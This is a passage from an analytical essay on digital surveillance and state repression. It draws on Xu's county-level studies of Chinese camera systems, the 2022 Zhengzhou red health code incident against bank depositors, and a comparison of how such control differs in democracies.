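Xu compared changes in counties that had finished a phase with changes in counties that hadn't, much as Wu and Meyer did in Indiana. After the first phase, counties with a completed system spent 11.6 per cent more on police, prosecutors and courts than the comparison predicted. Another method, which accounted for past spending, gave 3.6 per cent, and Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds. This spending also covers ordinary policing, so it is an imperfect measure of repression.

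The second phase offers more direct evidence, from 660 pilot counties that finished their camera systems between 2008 and 2012. The number of political prisoners in these counties rose by about 0.1 per county per year. The average was only 0.13, so Xu says the number almost doubled. The increase amounts to some 60 extra arrests a year across all the pilots. The result held without Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is heaviest. By 2017 the pilot counties no longer differed from the rest. The police may have already arrested most of the dissidents they could find, or people may have learned to hide.

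Welfare and agricultural spending grew more slowly in the counties with surveillance. After the cameras arrived, hospital beds were 2.4 per cent below the expected number, though welfare centres and school enrolment did not clearly change. Harvests were also lower, but they are an odd measure of government generosity. Pilot areas may also have been losing farmland to cities for other reasons. If Xu's interpretation is right, surveillance replaced some of the benefits that had kept people content, and the state used more force than before.

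Surveillance may also deter people the police never contact. *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (Xu, 2020) reports a survey experiment with more than 500 Chinese students. Both digital and human surveillance discouraged civic participation because people feared the state would target them for repression. Digital surveillance did less damage to trust between citizens and to the government's legitimacy than human surveillance did. That makes it attractive to a ruler, but the deterrence still depends on a credible threat of arrest.

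Somebody also has to carry out that threat. Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes Han Zhang's argument that information alone doesn't prevent protest. Local police and neighbourhood workers must act on it, and governments used to have few ways to check whether they did. Automation may therefore not free a state from needing people's cooperation. A government may instead use technology to watch the officials it still depends on.

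### The red codes of Henan

In June 2022, officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou tried to stop a protest by turning the health codes on people's phones red. Four rural banks in Henan province had blocked withdrawals since April, and customers planned to demand their money at the banking regulator's office in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital. During the pandemic, everyone needed a green code to enter public places. Red codes were meant for people with Covid and their close contacts.

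Officials turned the health codes of 1,317 depositors red, according to Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*. 446 of them were already in Zhengzhou. The other 871 were outside the province and saw the change when they scanned the city's code from home. One woman in Qingdao, hundreds of kilometres away, later found that her Qingdao code had also turned red.

Many of the 871 may have been deterred without a police visit, because the code made it pointless to travel to a city where they couldn't enter a station or a hotel. This is the clearest case in the evidence of a state using an obstacle where it might otherwise have used police, though nobody knows how many of them would have travelled without the code.

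Officials backed the red codes with force against people already in Zhengzhou. Chang and Luo (2022) report in *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app* that several people said their codes turned red when they scanned in at the main railway station. According to *Residents say China used health tracker for crowd control*, carried by MyNorthwest, police questioned a woman at her hotel about why she had come. Shortly afterwards her code turned red, despite a recent negative test, and a pandemic worker took her to a quarantine hotel. Witnesses told CNN, in a report carried by KTVZ, that police guarded a hotel where officials held dozens of depositors before putting them on trains home.

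The trick was also easy to detect, because depositors who had tested negative could compare their phones and see that they had only the banks in common. They complained online, the national press covered the story, and many codes soon turned green again. On 22 June the city's disciplinary authorities announced that Feng Xianbin, who ran "social management" in the epidemic department, and his deputy, Zhang Linlin, had ordered the red codes without authorisation. Feng lost his post and his party title, and Zhang was demoted. Three people who had carried out the order also faced discipline, including the head of the party committee's department for "stability maintenance".

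Bovens would recognise some accountability in this, since officials faced consequences. But the party investigated its own members and chose the punishments. The announcement didn't explain how the officials had obtained the banks' customer lists, and a lawyer told Sixth Tone that legal liability was still unresolved. By 8 July more depositors were reporting red codes, according to *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (Sixth Tone, 2022). Many said their codes turned green as soon as they rang the city's hotline.

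Two days later, hundreds of people protested anyway outside a branch of the central bank in Zhengzhou, where police and plainclothes security teams confronted them and roughed some of them up, Macau Daily Times (2022) reported. The following day the authorities promised to start repaying depositors, according to Central Banking's *Chinese authorities step in amid banking crisis in Henan*. Within about a month, the state had obstructed the protesters, then used violence against them, then promised repayment. The codes delayed the protest but didn't remove the grievance, and the violence suggests that officials would have used force if they hadn't had the codes.

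### Less force, or better-aimed force

Guriev and Treisman found less repression over time and Xu found more of it after surveillance, but both findings can be true because they measured different things. A country that stopped jailing thousands of people and instead jailed dozens, chosen more carefully, would show a decline in the first study and an increase in the second. The 60 or so extra arrests a year that Xu's figures imply would hardly register in a dataset that sorts dictators by whether they hold more than 100 or 1,000 prisoners.

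Surveillance can make force both more selective and more common. Suppose 100 organisers live among a city's 100,000 discontented residents. Police who can't tell them apart would have to detain about 50,000 people to catch half of the organisers, so a sensible government wouldn't try. But if a surveillance system produces a list of 200 suspects that includes 50 organisers, police could catch the same number with 200 arrests, and the government may go ahead. Each arrest would do far more to prevent protest, but there would be 200 arrests instead of none.

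In *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, Dragu and Lupu (2023) used a formal model in which technology can help protesters organise and also help the state stop them in advance. They found that such technology may strengthen authoritarian control by making many kinds of abuse easier.

The best evidence that steering replaces force is therefore narrow. Facial recognition seems to have reduced the need for patrol officers, and the red codes probably kept some people at home without a visit from the police. The evidence that digital control makes force more selective is stronger, because Xu measured arrests and spending directly. None of these studies found a state that had given up force against its opponents.

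### Why a democracy may be different

Chinese police can act on a list of suspects with little fear of judges, an opposition party or the press. In a democracy, the same list could lead to a lawsuit, as SyRI did in the Netherlands, and a detained organiser could ask a court to release her. The red codes caused a scandal even in China. In a country with a free press and competitive elections, the officials' superiors might have lost office too.

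Public knowledge of a system's purpose also matters more where people can vote. In two survey experiments with more than 2,000 respondents, *Public Response to Escalating Digital Control in China* (2025) found that people supported surveillance less when they knew the state meant to use it for mass monitoring and targeted repression. Chinese respondents could do little to act on that opinion, while voters elsewhere could elect a government that promised to switch the system off.

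The nudge trials come from a democracy, but their results don't easily apply to controlling opponents either. People reminded of an unpaid bill seldom have an organisation urging them to ignore it. A government that tried to discourage people from joining a strike would have to compete with the union's messages, and journalists might publish the messages the government sent. Most of the trials also encouraged things recipients had no strong reason to resist.

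These are reasons to expect weaker effects in democracies, but they don't show that democracies are safe. *Domestic Digital Repression and Cyber Peace* argues that new technologies are changing how all states repress, including democratic ones. Courts and newspapers can also respond only to what they know about. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor, revealed secret American surveillance programmes, and two years later Congress restricted the collection of phone records. Xu contrasts this with dictatorships, where surveillance kept growing. The contrast is fair, but the American programmes had operated for years before Snowden broke the law to expose them.
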